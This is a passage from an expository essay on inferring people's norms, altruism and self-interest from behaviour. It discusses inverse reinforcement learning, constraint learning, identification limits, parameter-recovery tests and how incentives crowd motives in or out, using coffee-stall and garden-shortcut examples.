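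Even with all three pairs, the estimated altruism levels were typically off by probably at least a quarter of a point, the full width of the range that the chefs' true levels came from. The method learned what the chefs wanted, but its altruism estimates could hardly have identified the most spiteful chef.

### Where the norm ends up

Refilling the coffee machine is worth $1 to Ana no matter who benefits. She may like the smell of fresh coffee, or she may think that whoever finds the machine empty ought to fill it. Regrouping people separates her concern for others from these two motives, but it doesn't separate the norm from self-interest, because both are part of her own reward.

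Observing Ana with more companions would not help separate her self-interest from her norm-following. As with any known reward, the observer could shift value between the selfish and norm components of Ana's own reward without changing what she does in any company. Her colleagues' behavior would not change either, because in this model they care about her own reward as a whole.

Regrouping can still help isolate fear of punishment. Suppose Ana refills the machine partly because Ben shouts at people who don't. If the observer's description of the situation includes the shouting, Ana's own reward has separate entries for filling the machine and for being near an angry Ben. Under the theorem, the observer can't move reward between the two. But if Ben only gives a disapproving look and the observer fails to record it, the observer could still mistake Ana's wish to avoid the look for a reward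 for filling the machine.

To separate the rest, the observer could assume that people care about what their colleagues gain but not about their colleagues' rules. Suppose Ana fills in a cleaning log every evening, which is worth $3 to her. Ben can watch the counter while she does it, and his other choices show that his λ is 0.5. If he cares about everything Ana wants, this is worth $1.50 to him. If he acts as though it were worth only 50 cents, the observer could conclude that Ana gains $1 from the log, perhaps as a bonus, and that the other $2 comes from the norm.

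But Ben may not realize how much the log matters to her. The assumption is also doubtful in general, since many people would help a colleague keep a religious fast even if they saw no point in it. Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula implies instead that altruists care about a companion's norms as much as about her comfort.

#### Fairness that looks like altruism

Some norms concern other people's payoffs, and the model may count these as altruism. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a standard formula for a dislike of inequality. For two people it is

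value = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

When a person is ahead, her utility equals (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff. She ranks her options exactly as someone with an altruism level of β / (1 − β) would, so if β is 1/3, her altruism level appears to be 0.5. When she is behind, it appears to be −α / (1 + α), which is −1/3 if α is 0.5. With the same preferences, she therefore seems kind to poorer colleagues and slightly spiteful to richer ones.

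Someone who follows the rule that whoever is ahead should share will look like an altruist as long as she stays ahead. Putting her with richer colleagues could reveal that she is following a rule, but not if the observer averages the two cases into a single level of altruism.

### When more than the company changes

People's altruism seems to vary with who receives it. In *The Effect of Group Attachment and Social Position on Prosocial Behavior*, participants in a dictator game gave an average of 2.84 units of money to strangers, 3.07 to people from their own village and 4.07 to fellow members of a farmers' group. *Prosocial Preferences Condition Decision Effort and Ingroup Biased Generosity in Intergroup Decision-Making* reports that the odds of a generous choice were about 22 times as high when the partner belonged to the participant's own group.

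If Ana's λ can differ between Ben and Cleo, the two equations from the café have three unknowns. They would hold, for example, if refilling were worth nothing to her in itself and her λ were 0.75 for Ben and 1.5 for Cleo. Observing her with a third colleague would add another equation but also another unknown.

An observer can look for such differences with a *round-robin* design, in which everyone interacts with everyone else. *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* describes how analysts split the results into what is typical of the person acting, what is typical of the partner and what is peculiar to the pair. If much of the variation in helping is peculiar to pairs, that casts doubt on the idea that each person has a single level of altruism. It doesn't rule the idea out, because people will help more when a particular colleague's needs happen to be easy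 for them to meet.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that agents know one another's rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who know each other. Mohamed and colleagues show that agents can cooperate without this knowledge. Each of their simulated agents learns what rewards it and assumes that the same things reward the others. In two of three games, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the others' true rewards. The agents had the same tastes in these games, so their guesses could be accurate. Suppose instead that Ana loves coffee and makes some for a colleague, assuming he loves it too, when he drinks only tea. An observer who assumes that she knows his tastes will conclude that she enjoys making coffee, and will overlook her kindness.

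#### Norms that depend on what others do

Another assumption is that an agent's reward doesn't depend on what its companions are currently doing. Villin and Dimitrakakis say this is not restrictive, because the description of the situation can include what the companions are doing. Liu and Lin (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* They study firms whose payoffs may depend in any way on what their rivals do, and prove that the observer then can't rule out potential shaping, however many different rivals they see. The shifted reward can vary with the rival's action, so it fits every rival equally well.

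Under a conditional norm of the kind Bicchieri describes, Ana may mind leaving the machine empty only when her colleagues are doing their share. To recover a reward that depends on others' behavior in this way, the observer needs to see Ana with colleagues who behave in enough different ways, and also after a change in what actions lead to, such as a machine that empties faster. In the smallest case Liu and Lin consider, with two situations and two actions for each side, the observer needs two sets of consequences and three patterns of behavior by the other side.

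The companions must also differ enough to be informative. Three rivals who enter a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy a rank condition while revealing almost nothing. Liu and Lin calculate that if such differences are a tenth as large, about 100 times as much data is needed. They illustrate the problem with the routes where both American Airlines and Southwest appear in their data. Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so the data contain little evidence of how American behaves without it.

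An observer who can choose whom people interact with has an advantage. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that even unlimited data on how someone responds to one fixed partner may not be enough to predict how they will respond to another. In their main example, rangers vary their patrols and watch how poachers respond to learn what the poachers want. With well-chosen patrols, the loss from acting on a mistaken estimate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of patrols, so halving it takes about four times as many.

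### Learning altruism from human players

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods only on programs that followed their reward formula. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to 300 Americans playing a similar cooking game. Each participant made onion soup in one half of a kitchen. A second player worked in the other half, where the onions were farther from the stove. Participants did not know that this player was a computer program. They could pass it onions across a bridge, which left them less time to make their own soups.

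In the first round, participants who identified as Latino passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and those who identified as White passed 0.14. The researchers learned a reward function for each group from this round. On a scale where onions in one's own pot were worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

The design excludes some rival explanations. No participant had received help yet, so they were not returning a favor. They earned $2 whatever their score, so sharing did not affect their pay. The program behaved the same way toward everyone in that round, so its behavior can't explain the difference between the groups.

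Participants may have had other motives. The program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, so they may have been following a rule about helping people who ask. They may also have thought it fair to make up for the worse kitchen, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, or have wanted to make a good impression. Every participant met a partner with the same needs, so the learned values cannot separate these motives from concern for the partner. It is also not entirely clear what the 0.27 measures, because the recordings used for learning stop when an onion reaches the bridge or the pot, before the other player can pick up a shared onion.

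In the second round, the participants moved to the worse side of the kitchen, and the program helped half of them. In the third round, all of them returned to the better side. Those the program had helped shared significantly more than they had in the first round, while the rest hardly changed. A fixed level of altruism can't explain this. The participants who received help may have been repaying a favor, or they may have learned that players in this game are supposed to help each other.

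Changing the participants' partner would separate some of these motives. The researchers could pair the same participants with a partner who has plenty of onions nearby but still asks for help. Participants who cared about the partner's score would have little reason to share, while those who thought they should help anyone who asks would keep sharing.

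## Inferring norms as prohibitions shared across tasks

An observer can also watch people pursue different goals. What someone gains by breaking a rule depends on her goal, but many rules apply whatever the goal is. A driver who is late for work and one who is out to enjoy the scenery have different goals, but both are supposed to stop at red lights. Some machine-learning researchers therefore treat self-interest as a goal that changes from task to task, and a norm as a prohibition that stays the same.

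Suppose a woman never cuts through her neighbor's garden. Crossing it would save her 1 minute on the way to the mailbox, 5 minutes on the way to the shop and 30 minutes on the way to the station, where the road detours around a railway line. If she chooses rationally and minds extra walking equally on every errand, staying out of the garden is worth at least 30 minutes of walking to her.

| Possible reason for avoiding the garden | Do the three errands rule it out? |
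|---|---|
| She likes the shop windows along the road to the shop | Yes, because she avoids the garden on other errands too |
| She dislikes wet grass as much as a 10-minute walk | Yes, because she would cross to save 30 minutes |
| She thinks trespassing is wrong and would walk 2 hours to avoid it | No |
| She has a severe allergy to the neighbor's flowers | No |
| She is very afraid of the neighbor's dog | No |
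| She cares a great deal about the neighbor's seedlings | No |

The trip to the mailbox alone would have ruled out only reasons worth less than a minute to her. But the allergy, the fear of the dog, and the worry about the seedlings all apply on every errand, just as a rule would. The first two are selfish motives, and the third is concern for others. If she still avoided the garden when crossing it would save two hours, the lower bound would rise to two hours, but a strong enough allergy could still explain her behavior.

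To tell whether she stays off the neighbor's property because of an allergy or a rule, the observer has to change something other than her errand, as in the experiments that removed one motive at a time. If the neighbor says she may cross whenever she likes, an allergy would still keep her out, but respect for his property would not.

### Learning from the shortcuts nobody takes

Researchers call this approach *inverse constraint learning*. They assume that the demonstrator solves a *constrained decision problem*, in which she looks for the policy π that will

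maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

Here r is the reward from her current goal, c assigns a cost to each forbidden action, and J is the total reward or cost she expects over the task. If the limit δ is zero and costs are never negative, the prohibition is *hard* and she never breaks it. If δ is larger, the prohibition is *soft*, and she may sometimes break it as long as her expected total cost stays within δ.

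Most methods assume that the observer already knows r, which again means declaring the selfish part known. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, then infer that the demonstrator considers something forbidden if it would have paid well and she didn't do it. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Compute the most rewarding policy under the prohibition inferred so far. At the start there is none.
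2. Find the prohibition that most penalizes the computed policies compared with what the demonstrator did.
3. Return to the first step with the new prohibition.

The first route this method computes to the station goes through the garden, so the observer forbids the garden. If the next route goes through the neighbor's garage, she forbids the garage too, and continues until the computed route is no better than the one the real walker takes.

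Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the computed policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true prohibition at most slightly more than she does. This guarantee doesn't require the inferred prohibition to be correct. In one test, where they added random errors to the demonstrator's movements, the method did not recover the prohibition exactly, but its policy was as safe as the demonstrator and earned more. That may be enough for a robot, but someone estimating motives needs to infer the prohibition more accurately.

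### Why one task is not enough

When an observer sees only one errand, almost everything the demonstrator did not do can look forbidden. On her walk to the station, for example, the woman didn't enter the garden, the park or the side streets. Many methods also assume that people vary their choices, so they predict that she will sometimes enter each of these places. Forbidding all of them then makes the observed walk more likely under the model.

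One remedy is to infer only the prohibitions needed to explain the behavior. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a demonstrator who takes a detour on a grid. Several forbidden regions would fit her path, but only one, across the middle of the grid, explains the detour. The others cover places she had little reason to visit. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it will miss any real prohibition that did not get in her way.

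Scheutz and Little take the opposite approach in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated shopper treats an action as obligatory once it has seen someone take it, and treats all other actions in that situation as forbidden. If it then sees someone else act differently there, it classifies both actions as permitted. After watching two shoppers take different routes to the baskets, pick up a basket and later pay, it concludes that either route is allowed but that shoppers must take a basket and must pay. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their shopper considers forbidden may only be a poor choice. Similarly, an action it considers obligatory, such as taking a basket, may only be convenient. Watching a different errand could reveal this, because someone buying one carton of milk would probably skip the basket but still pay.

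Kim and colleagues tested the value of extra tasks with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators were programs that treated this as forbidden. Each of ten tasks required reaching a different place. From one task, the method inferred so many imaginary walls that they would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate set of walls from each task and then combining the ten sets also failed, probably because each set contained many imaginary walls. The method approximately recovered the maze when it fitted a single set of walls to all ten tasks at once.

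An observer would need far more variety to identify a prohibition completely. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of situation and action, so 10 places with 4 possible moves in each would need 40. Every demonstrator must do as well as the prohibition allows and be able to do better by breaking it, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Even then, the observer learns the costs only relative to one another. For tasks that continue indefinitely, this condition seems too optimistic, because potential shaping can move a cost from one moment to another without changing which policies stay within the limit.

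Kim and colleagues consider full identification unrealistic and offer a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same source as the observed ones, a policy that follows the learned prohibition will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. A policy that is safe on average can still make a bad mistake on a rare errand. The rare errands where breaking the prohibition would save 30 minutes also reveal the most about the walker.

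### When the goals are unknown

An observer often doesn't know what each person is trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that she can still learn which behavior is certainly allowed if everyone she watches obeys the rules.

Suppose an observer sees that one resident crosses the village green ten times a week and never uses the towpath, while another uses the towpath four times a week and never crosses the green. The observer doesn't know why. If the village's rules only limit weighted totals of such activities, five crossings and two trips along the towpath must also be allowed, because this is halfway between the two residents' habits and so stays within every limit they both respect. The set of all weighted averages of the observed behavior is called its *convex hull*.

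Lindner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, the observer can't be sure that any behavior outside the hull is allowed. For each such behavior, some combination of goals and rules would forbid it and still make everyone's observed behavior optimal. Ten crossings and four trips along the towpath, for example, might exceed a limit on the two together. The hull therefore contains exactly the behavior allowed under every set of rules compatible with the data.

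In a driving simulation, the researchers learned the limits from cars turning left and right at an intersection, then used them to find a policy for driving straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, their method drove safely and well. With fewer demonstrations, it sometimes failed to find a policy inside the hull, and the car stood still before the intersection. Policies based on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

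Staying inside the hull is useful for a machine that must not offend anyone, but it reveals little about motives, because a neighbor's garden that nobody crosses and a swamp that nobody has any reason to enter both lie outside the hull. Kim and colleagues also object that a learner confined to averages of past behavior may do very badly on a new task.

#### Learning the goal and the prohibition together

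The observer faces a harder problem if she wants to learn both people's goals and what they consider forbidden. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that many combinations of reward and prohibition produce the same behavior, and that learning both would require a way of preferring some combinations to others. This is consistent with the work of Lindner and colleagues, who identify behavior that is safe under all the possibilities without identifying the goals or the prohibition.

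In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) nevertheless try to learn both preferences and shared prohibitions. They simulate one walker who likes grass and another who likes rocks, on a grid with water that neither can enter. A program receives 20 unlabeled walks, sorts them by apparent preference, and estimates what each kind of walker likes. It then marks an unvisited square as forbidden if doing so makes the walks sufficiently more likely.

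Over 50 runs, the program found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, and about 87% of the squares it marked were forbidden. The rest were harmless squares that nobody had visited. Distinguishing the two tastes helped little. When the program assumed that all the walkers had the same taste, the figures were 93.5% and about 86%, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

The program also inferred that both walkers disliked water, so it attributed their avoidance to both a dislike and a prohibition. Since neither walker ever entered the water, a strong enough dislike alone would explain their behavior just as well. This is the allergy problem again, and observing a third walker who also avoided water would not solve it.

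### Rules that people sometimes break

A single violation is enough to refute a hard prohibition. In the model Shah and colleagues use, a walk that breaks one has a probability of zero, so the program excludes any rule forbidding a square that someone has entered. If the woman once ran through the garden to stop a toddler from reaching the road, an observer using this model would have to conclude there was no rule against entering the garden.

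Gaurav and colleagues therefore learn soft prohibitions, which have to hold only on average. In their example of a rule against using more than 3 units of energy, a trip that uses 4 units can be acceptable if others use less, whereas a hard prohibition would rule it out. Their method still assumes that the demonstrator does as well as she can within the limit. If she doesn't, they expect it to learn a different prohibition that makes her behavior look optimal. A walker who takes the long way because she is lost could then appear to be following a rule against the short way.

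One could also give the rule a weight, to be traded off against other goals such as saving time. Suppose the woman crosses the garden on 10% of errands when this saves her 5 minutes and on 50% when it saves her 30. If she is noisily rational, keeping out is worth 30 minutes to her, because at that saving she is as likely to cross as not. Scheutz and Little report that their group's earlier methods could infer the weights of several norms from behavior, including norms that conflict, but were practical only in small domains.

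A limit and a penalty can lead to different behavior. Suppose a perfectly rational woman thinks it is acceptable to cross the garden once a week on average, and she always uses up this allowance. In weeks when crossing saves 5 minutes each day, she crosses once. To explain this with a penalty, an observer would have to set it at exactly 5 minutes per crossing, because she would cross every day if it were lower and never if it were higher. In weeks when crossing saves 30 minutes, she still crosses once, so the penalty would have to be exactly 30 minutes, and no single penalty fits both kinds of week. This is an instance of a general result by Lindner and colleagues, who show that there may be no shared penalty that explains two demonstrators with different goals, even if the observer knows both goals. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the same prohibition have a different weight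 in each task.

Comparing errands can therefore show whether someone limits how often she crosses or weighs each crossing against the time it saves. If she crosses more often when it saves more time, that suggests weighing rather than a fixed limit, which would keep her crossings equally frequent whatever she saved. But she might treat a crossing as being as bad as losing 30 minutes either because she respects the rule or because she has a moderate allergy. Allowing violations makes the model more realistic, but it also makes a norm harder to distinguish from an ordinary dislike.

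Modeling a norm as a prohibition rather than a penalty can also change predictions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a demonstrator always avoids a route worth 10 and takes one worth 9. A prohibition on the first route would fully explain this behavior, but so would a penalty slightly greater than 1, say 1.1, for using it. If the second route were worth only 8.8, someone who considers the first route forbidden would still avoid it, but someone who minds the penalty would take it, because 10 − 1.1 = 8.9.

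### Mistaking precautions for rules

An observer who knows the demonstrator's goals may still learn the wrong prohibition, even when the demonstrator never breaks a hard prohibition. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under idealized conditions inverse constraint learning finds the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all situations from which a violation has become unavoidable.

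A cyclist rides down a steep lane that ends at the open gate of a garden. At full speed, she needs 10 meters to stop. If she never enters the garden, she also never rides at full speed within 10 meters of the gate. An observer who sees many such rides will infer a prohibition on riding fast near the gate, although the only rule is to keep out of the garden.

The data can't correct this mistake, because the two prohibitions allow the same behavior. Anyone who stays out of the garden also avoids every situation that leads there unavoidably, and anyone who avoids all those situations stays out of the garden, since being in the garden is one of them. The same policies are therefore best under both prohibitions, whatever the goal.

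Qadri and colleagues confirmed this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of starting point and destination. The learned region closely matched the obstacle for the car that could steer and change speed quickly, but was noticeably larger for the more sluggish car. They suggest that earlier researchers may have overlooked the problem because they mostly studied agile systems.

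A prohibition learned from a sluggish demonstrator is too strict for an agile learner. A runner who learned from a cyclist would slow down 10 meters before the gate, even though he can stop within a step. The reverse does little harm, because a cyclist who learns the rule from people on foot can work out when to brake. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate prohibition from each of several demonstrators with different abilities and keeping only what all the prohibitions have in common. They leave testing this to future work. The method would remove the cyclist's precautions from the learned rule, but not avoidance caused by an allergy that all the demonstrators shared.

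### Rules that depend on the past

Many norms depend on what happened earlier. Whether the woman may cross the garden today could depend on what the neighbor told her last month. An observer who records only where she is and what she does will see her cross some weeks and not others, and may conclude there is no rule.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, demonstrate the difficulty with a simulated robot that cares for a patient. The patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent to care. The robot should follow the most recent signal, but its description of the current situation doesn't include past signals. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that depends only on the current situation, so the best policy for that reward can't take past signals into account either. Over 500 trials, each based on 30 demonstrations of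 the correct behavior, the learned policy was wrong in 30% to 70% of time steps, which is about as good as tossing a coin.

The researchers' alternative expresses norms in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". The robot's rule is that once the patient consents, it must provide care until the patient withdraws consent, and after that it must not provide care until the patient consents again. To learn such rules, a program searches for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a randomly acting agent would. It measures a violation by counting the moments one would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula, and it gives later moments less weight.

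The comparison is arguably unfair, since ordinary methods would also solve the problem if the description of the situation included the patient's last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which parts of the past to include already knows most of the norm. This is a good reply, but it applies partly to their own method, which needs a list of relevant facts, such as whether the patient is giving consent now.

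A formula that describes the behavior also doesn't show that the demonstrator respects it as a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach can describe an agent that only maximizes a reward. This is a disadvantage for separating motives, because a cat that always comes for food when it hears a can opener would satisfy a short formula too.

### Choosing errands and imagining violations

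*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), describes a program that tries to get more information from each demonstration by choosing the next task itself. The program generates several versions of the prohibition that fit the data so far and looks for a point where the boundary is most uncertain. It then picks a starting point and a destination so that the best route between them will probably run along the boundary at that point. In simulations and with a real robot arm, the prohibitions inferred from these demonstrations were more accurate than those inferred from randomly chosen tasks.

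An observer could apply the same idea to the walker by asking her to run an errand whose shortest route crosses a corner of the garden. The route she takes would show where she thinks the garden begins. To learn how strongly she wants to stay out, the observer should instead choose errands for which cutting through the garden saves more and more distance.

Collecting examples of forbidden behavior can be dangerous, so Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only demonstrations that obey the prohibition. Their program first learns from these demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then generates small changes to the demonstrated behavior that would have earned more reward, and treats them as examples of what may be forbidden. If a demonstrator could have done better by moving slightly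 to one side but didn't, the program also infers that the demonstrator was probably at the edge of something forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this method learned safer prohibitions than earlier methods that also worked from fixed records, even though those methods had data that could include violations.

The accuracy of the imagined improvements depends on how well the observer knows the goal, and Zhang and colleagues assume the goal is known in their main experiments. If the woman takes the road because she enjoys the walk, a program that assumes she only wants to save time will count crossing the garden as an improvement and infer that something forbids it.

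## Testing a claimed separation and stating what remains uncertain

An estimate of how much people respect a rule can be wrong because the data could not distinguish respect from self-interest, because the method detects respect where there is none, or because the experiment changed the norm. Each failure leaves signs that a reader can look for.

### Can the data tell the explanations apart?

The place to start is a list of everything that could produce the behavior. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to give rival explanations a genuine chance and to put as much effort into them as into their favorite. The next step is to count equations. The owner of the coffee stall, who took down the camera and then had a sponsor compensate the seller, can write her formula as

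log-odds of paying = kN + kA + kS − kc

Taking down the camera removes kS, compensating the seller removes kA, and a new price changes c. Each combination she tries gives one equation in the four unknowns kN, kA, kS and k. She can solve for all four only if she has four independent equations, meaning the system has rank 4.

| What the owner tries | Rank | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| All three arrangements, at $1 and $3 | 4 | N, A and S are worth $1 each |
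| The same without the compensated seller | 3 | S is $1, and N + A is $2 |
| All three arrangements, only at $3 | 3 | N + A + S is $3, and A equals S |
| Camera always on, at $1 and $3 | 2 | N + A + S is $3 |

With only one price, she can't convert her results into dollars. If k is 0.693, each of the three motives is worth $1. If k is twice that, the norm is worth $2 and the other two motives 50 cents each. Both values of k give the same shares of customers paying $3: 50%, 33% and 20%. She knows the motives add up to $3 only because exactly half of the customers pay when the camera is on.

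The count covers only the explanations on her list. A habit that makes paying more attractive to everyone adds a fifth unknown, which appears in every equation beside kN, so the rank stays at 4. To separate the habit from kN, she would need an arrangement without the rule, like the version of the traffic-light task whose instructions stated no rule. *When the Norm is Wrong* (2026), a study of why households take up microfinance, similarly assumes that the characteristics of a household's peers matter only through the peers' own decisions to borrow. If a household also borrowed because a wealthy neighbor could help it repay, the model would have no term for this and could count it as a norm.

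A design can also pass the rank check and be nearly useless, as in Liu and Lin's example of three almost identical rivals. If the sponsor covers only 5% of the seller's loss, the rank is still 4, but the share of customers who pay $1 falls only from 66.7% to 65.9%. With 1,000 customers in each arrangement, chance could easily produce a difference that size.

Researchers who use Bayesian methods can compare the range of values they considered plausible for a quantity before seeing the data with the range afterwards. If the range has hardly narrowed, the data contained little information about that quantity. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), one range became wider. People's choices about giving were not enough to show why an experimental treatment had changed their behavior, but adding data from a task in which they compared numbers made the estimates much more precise.

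*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) is a good example of how to report such limits. The researchers ran public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages and estimated two numbers for each person, an altruism weight and the influence of the group's previous average contribution. They explain that the second number is a product of two quantities the data cannot separate, and that their method does not distinguish the norm from reputation, sanctions or beliefs about what others believe. The altruism weight is also ambiguous because it measures the satisfaction of giving, which may come from doing what one ought to do rather than from concern for the other villagers.

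### Can the method recover motives that are already known?

The rank shows what could be learned from unlimited data. Researchers use a *parameter-recovery* test to find out how well a method works with a realistic amount. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes four steps: estimate the motives of real participants, simulate the choices that people with those motives would make, apply the method to the simulated choices, and compare the new estimates with the ones used in the simulation.

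In a successful test, the two sets of estimates agree closely. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports simulations of 200 datasets, in which the correlations between true and recovered values for the best model were 0.948 and 0.996. It also reports simulating data from each of the competing models, and the model that generated the data explained it best every time. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports a test closer to the question of motives. With 50 simulated players, about as many as in the real experiment, the method distinguished with high accuracy between free-riders, altruists and people who cooperate when others do.

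Recovery can also be good for one motive and poor for another, which a single average for the whole model would hide. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits models of self-interest, altruism and comparison with others, using up to nine parameters. In the model used for the main results, the researchers could recover the parameter for how altruism levels off or grows with the amounts at stake better than the matching parameters for self-interest and comparison. This was because the payoffs in their experiment happened to be more informative about altruism.

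A high correlation between a method's estimates and the true strength of the norm does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a method that always reported twice the true strength would correlate perfectly. Readers also need to know the typical error in dollars and whether the method tends to overstate one motive whenever it understates another.

The most useful simulations include people who don't fit the model. Suppose the owner simulates customers with no respect for the rule at all. One in five pays every time out of habit, whatever the price. The rest have $1 of concern for the seller, $1 of fear and a k of 0.693. She then applies her formula as if everyone were alike:

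| Arrangement | Share paying $1 | Share paying $3 | Estimated k | Estimated worth of all motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 73% | 47% | 0.57 | $2.77 |
| Camera off | 60% | 36% | 0.49 | $1.83 |
| Camera off, seller compensated | 47% | 29% | 0.38 | $0.65 |

She would report a norm worth 65 cents where none exists. The estimates of k would reveal the mistake, because they would differ between rows and the formula requires k to be the same in every row. In her real data k was the same, which is evidence against a fixed group of habitual payers but not against a mild habit that everyone shares. For a similar purpose, Carpenter and Robbett simulated choosers who cared only about the rated norm.

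### Does it predict behavior under a new incentive?

A good fit to the original data is not evidence that the split between motives is correct. Suppose the owner has tried removing the camera but has not tried compensating the seller. If one analyst attributes the remaining $2 of motive to the norm and another attributes it to concern for the seller, both will reproduce her four percentages exactly.

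Testing new customers in the same conditions would not help tell the two explanations apart. Changing the price to $2 would not help either, because both analysts predict that half of the unobserved customers will pay it. The test has to change something that matters to only one of the explanations. If a sponsor compensates the seller, the first analyst predicts that 67% of customers will still pay $1, and the second predicts 33%. In the actual test, 50% pay, so both predictions are wrong.

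She should write the predictions down before the trial, because either analyst could easily explain the result afterwards. Even then, a prediction may fail either because the analyst misjudged the motives or because the new incentive changed them.

### Incentives that change the norm

The honesty-box formula assumes that adding or removing one incentive does not change people's other motives. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) call this the separability assumption and survey fifty experiments that allow a test of it. They often found *crowding out*, in which a payment or fine weakens people's other motives and so achieves less than it would among purely selfish people. In 31% of the experiments they found the opposite, *crowding in*. Their "social preferences" include both ethical commitments and concern for others, so these results do not show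 which of the two changed.

In one experiment, 192 German students could contribute to a shared project. Purely selfish students would have contributed 25 units, but the average was 37. When the researchers offered a large bonus to the highest contributor, the average rose to 53, while the prediction for selfish students rose to 50. An observer who saw only the students with the large bonus would have found almost no evidence of motives other than self-interest.

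Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the giving that self-interest could not explain, and that each extra unit of bonus added 0.31 units of contributions, instead of the 0.42 they would expect if the bonus left motives other than self-interest unchanged. Both estimates come from a straight line drawn through only two bonus levels, so the data can't show whether contributions actually rise linearly with the bonus.

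An experiment with Colombian villagers had the opposite result. The villagers shared an imaginary natural resource. With no fine for taking too much, they took 44% less than would have maximized their own earnings. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish villagers were predicted to take.

Incentives can have such effects because they carry information. Customers may take a camera as a sign that the owner distrusts them, or that many people steal. Similarly, announcing heavy penalties for tax evasion can reveal how common evasion is. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control*, tested the effect of distrust on online workers who were copying information from pictures of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip unreadable pictures, but the researchers told some of them that they would not be paid if they skipped more than 8 out of 20. Workers could still shirk by entering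 false information. The control reduced correct work by 5.5% on average, and by 8.7% among those who had spent the most time on the task beforehand, when nobody was checking.

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In *Fee vs Fine*, people could take money but faced a penalty for doing so. When the penalty was a fine imposed afterwards, it had no significant effect on the total taken, but some people took more than they would have without it and others stopped taking money.

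More recent evidence on payments for conservation is less worrying. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combines experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other resource users made 44,540 decisions. Payments increased conservation, and on average people conserved no less after the payments ended than if they had never been paid. The researchers caution that weaknesses in the experiments limit how widely this applies.

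This does not contradict the earlier survey, which mostly concerns behavior while an incentive is in force. The motives could weaken during the payments and recover afterward. It also doesn't settle what happens at the coffee stall, because a camera is a threat rather than a reward.

### Reporting a range

The owner cannot rule out such effects from her own data, so she should find out how much her answer depends on assuming there are none. Her calculation put the norm, concern for the seller and fear of being caught at $1 each. If taking down the camera weakened the norm by making customers think nobody minds, the $1 that disappeared with the camera may have been fear, lost respect for the rule, or some of each. In that case, the norm was worth between $1 and $2 while the camera was on.

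Other assumptions give other ranges, if no motive is negative:

| What the owner assumes | Norm while the camera is on | Fear of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change affects the norm | $1 | $1 |
| Removing the camera may weaken the norm | $1 to $2 | $0 to $1 |
| Removing the camera may weaken or strengthen it | $0 to $2 | $0 to $2 |
| Removing the camera and compensating the seller may each weaken it | $1 to $3 | $0 to $1 |

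Observing more customers would not narrow these ranges, but other kinds of evidence could. She might ask raters how wrong it is to take coffee without paying, with and without the camera. If the ratings implied that the norm kept at least three-quarters of its strength without the camera, the norm could have been worth at most $1.33 with it. She could also wait for the camera to break. If customers knew it was awaiting repair, they would have nothing to fear from it but no reason to think the owner had stopped caring. While it was broken, 67% would pay $1 if the whole $1 was fear, and 80% would if it was all lost respect for the rule.

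### When the model of decision-making is wrong

These ranges still depend on the assumption that customers are noisily rational. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's model of the planner is slightly wrong. They measure this distance on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

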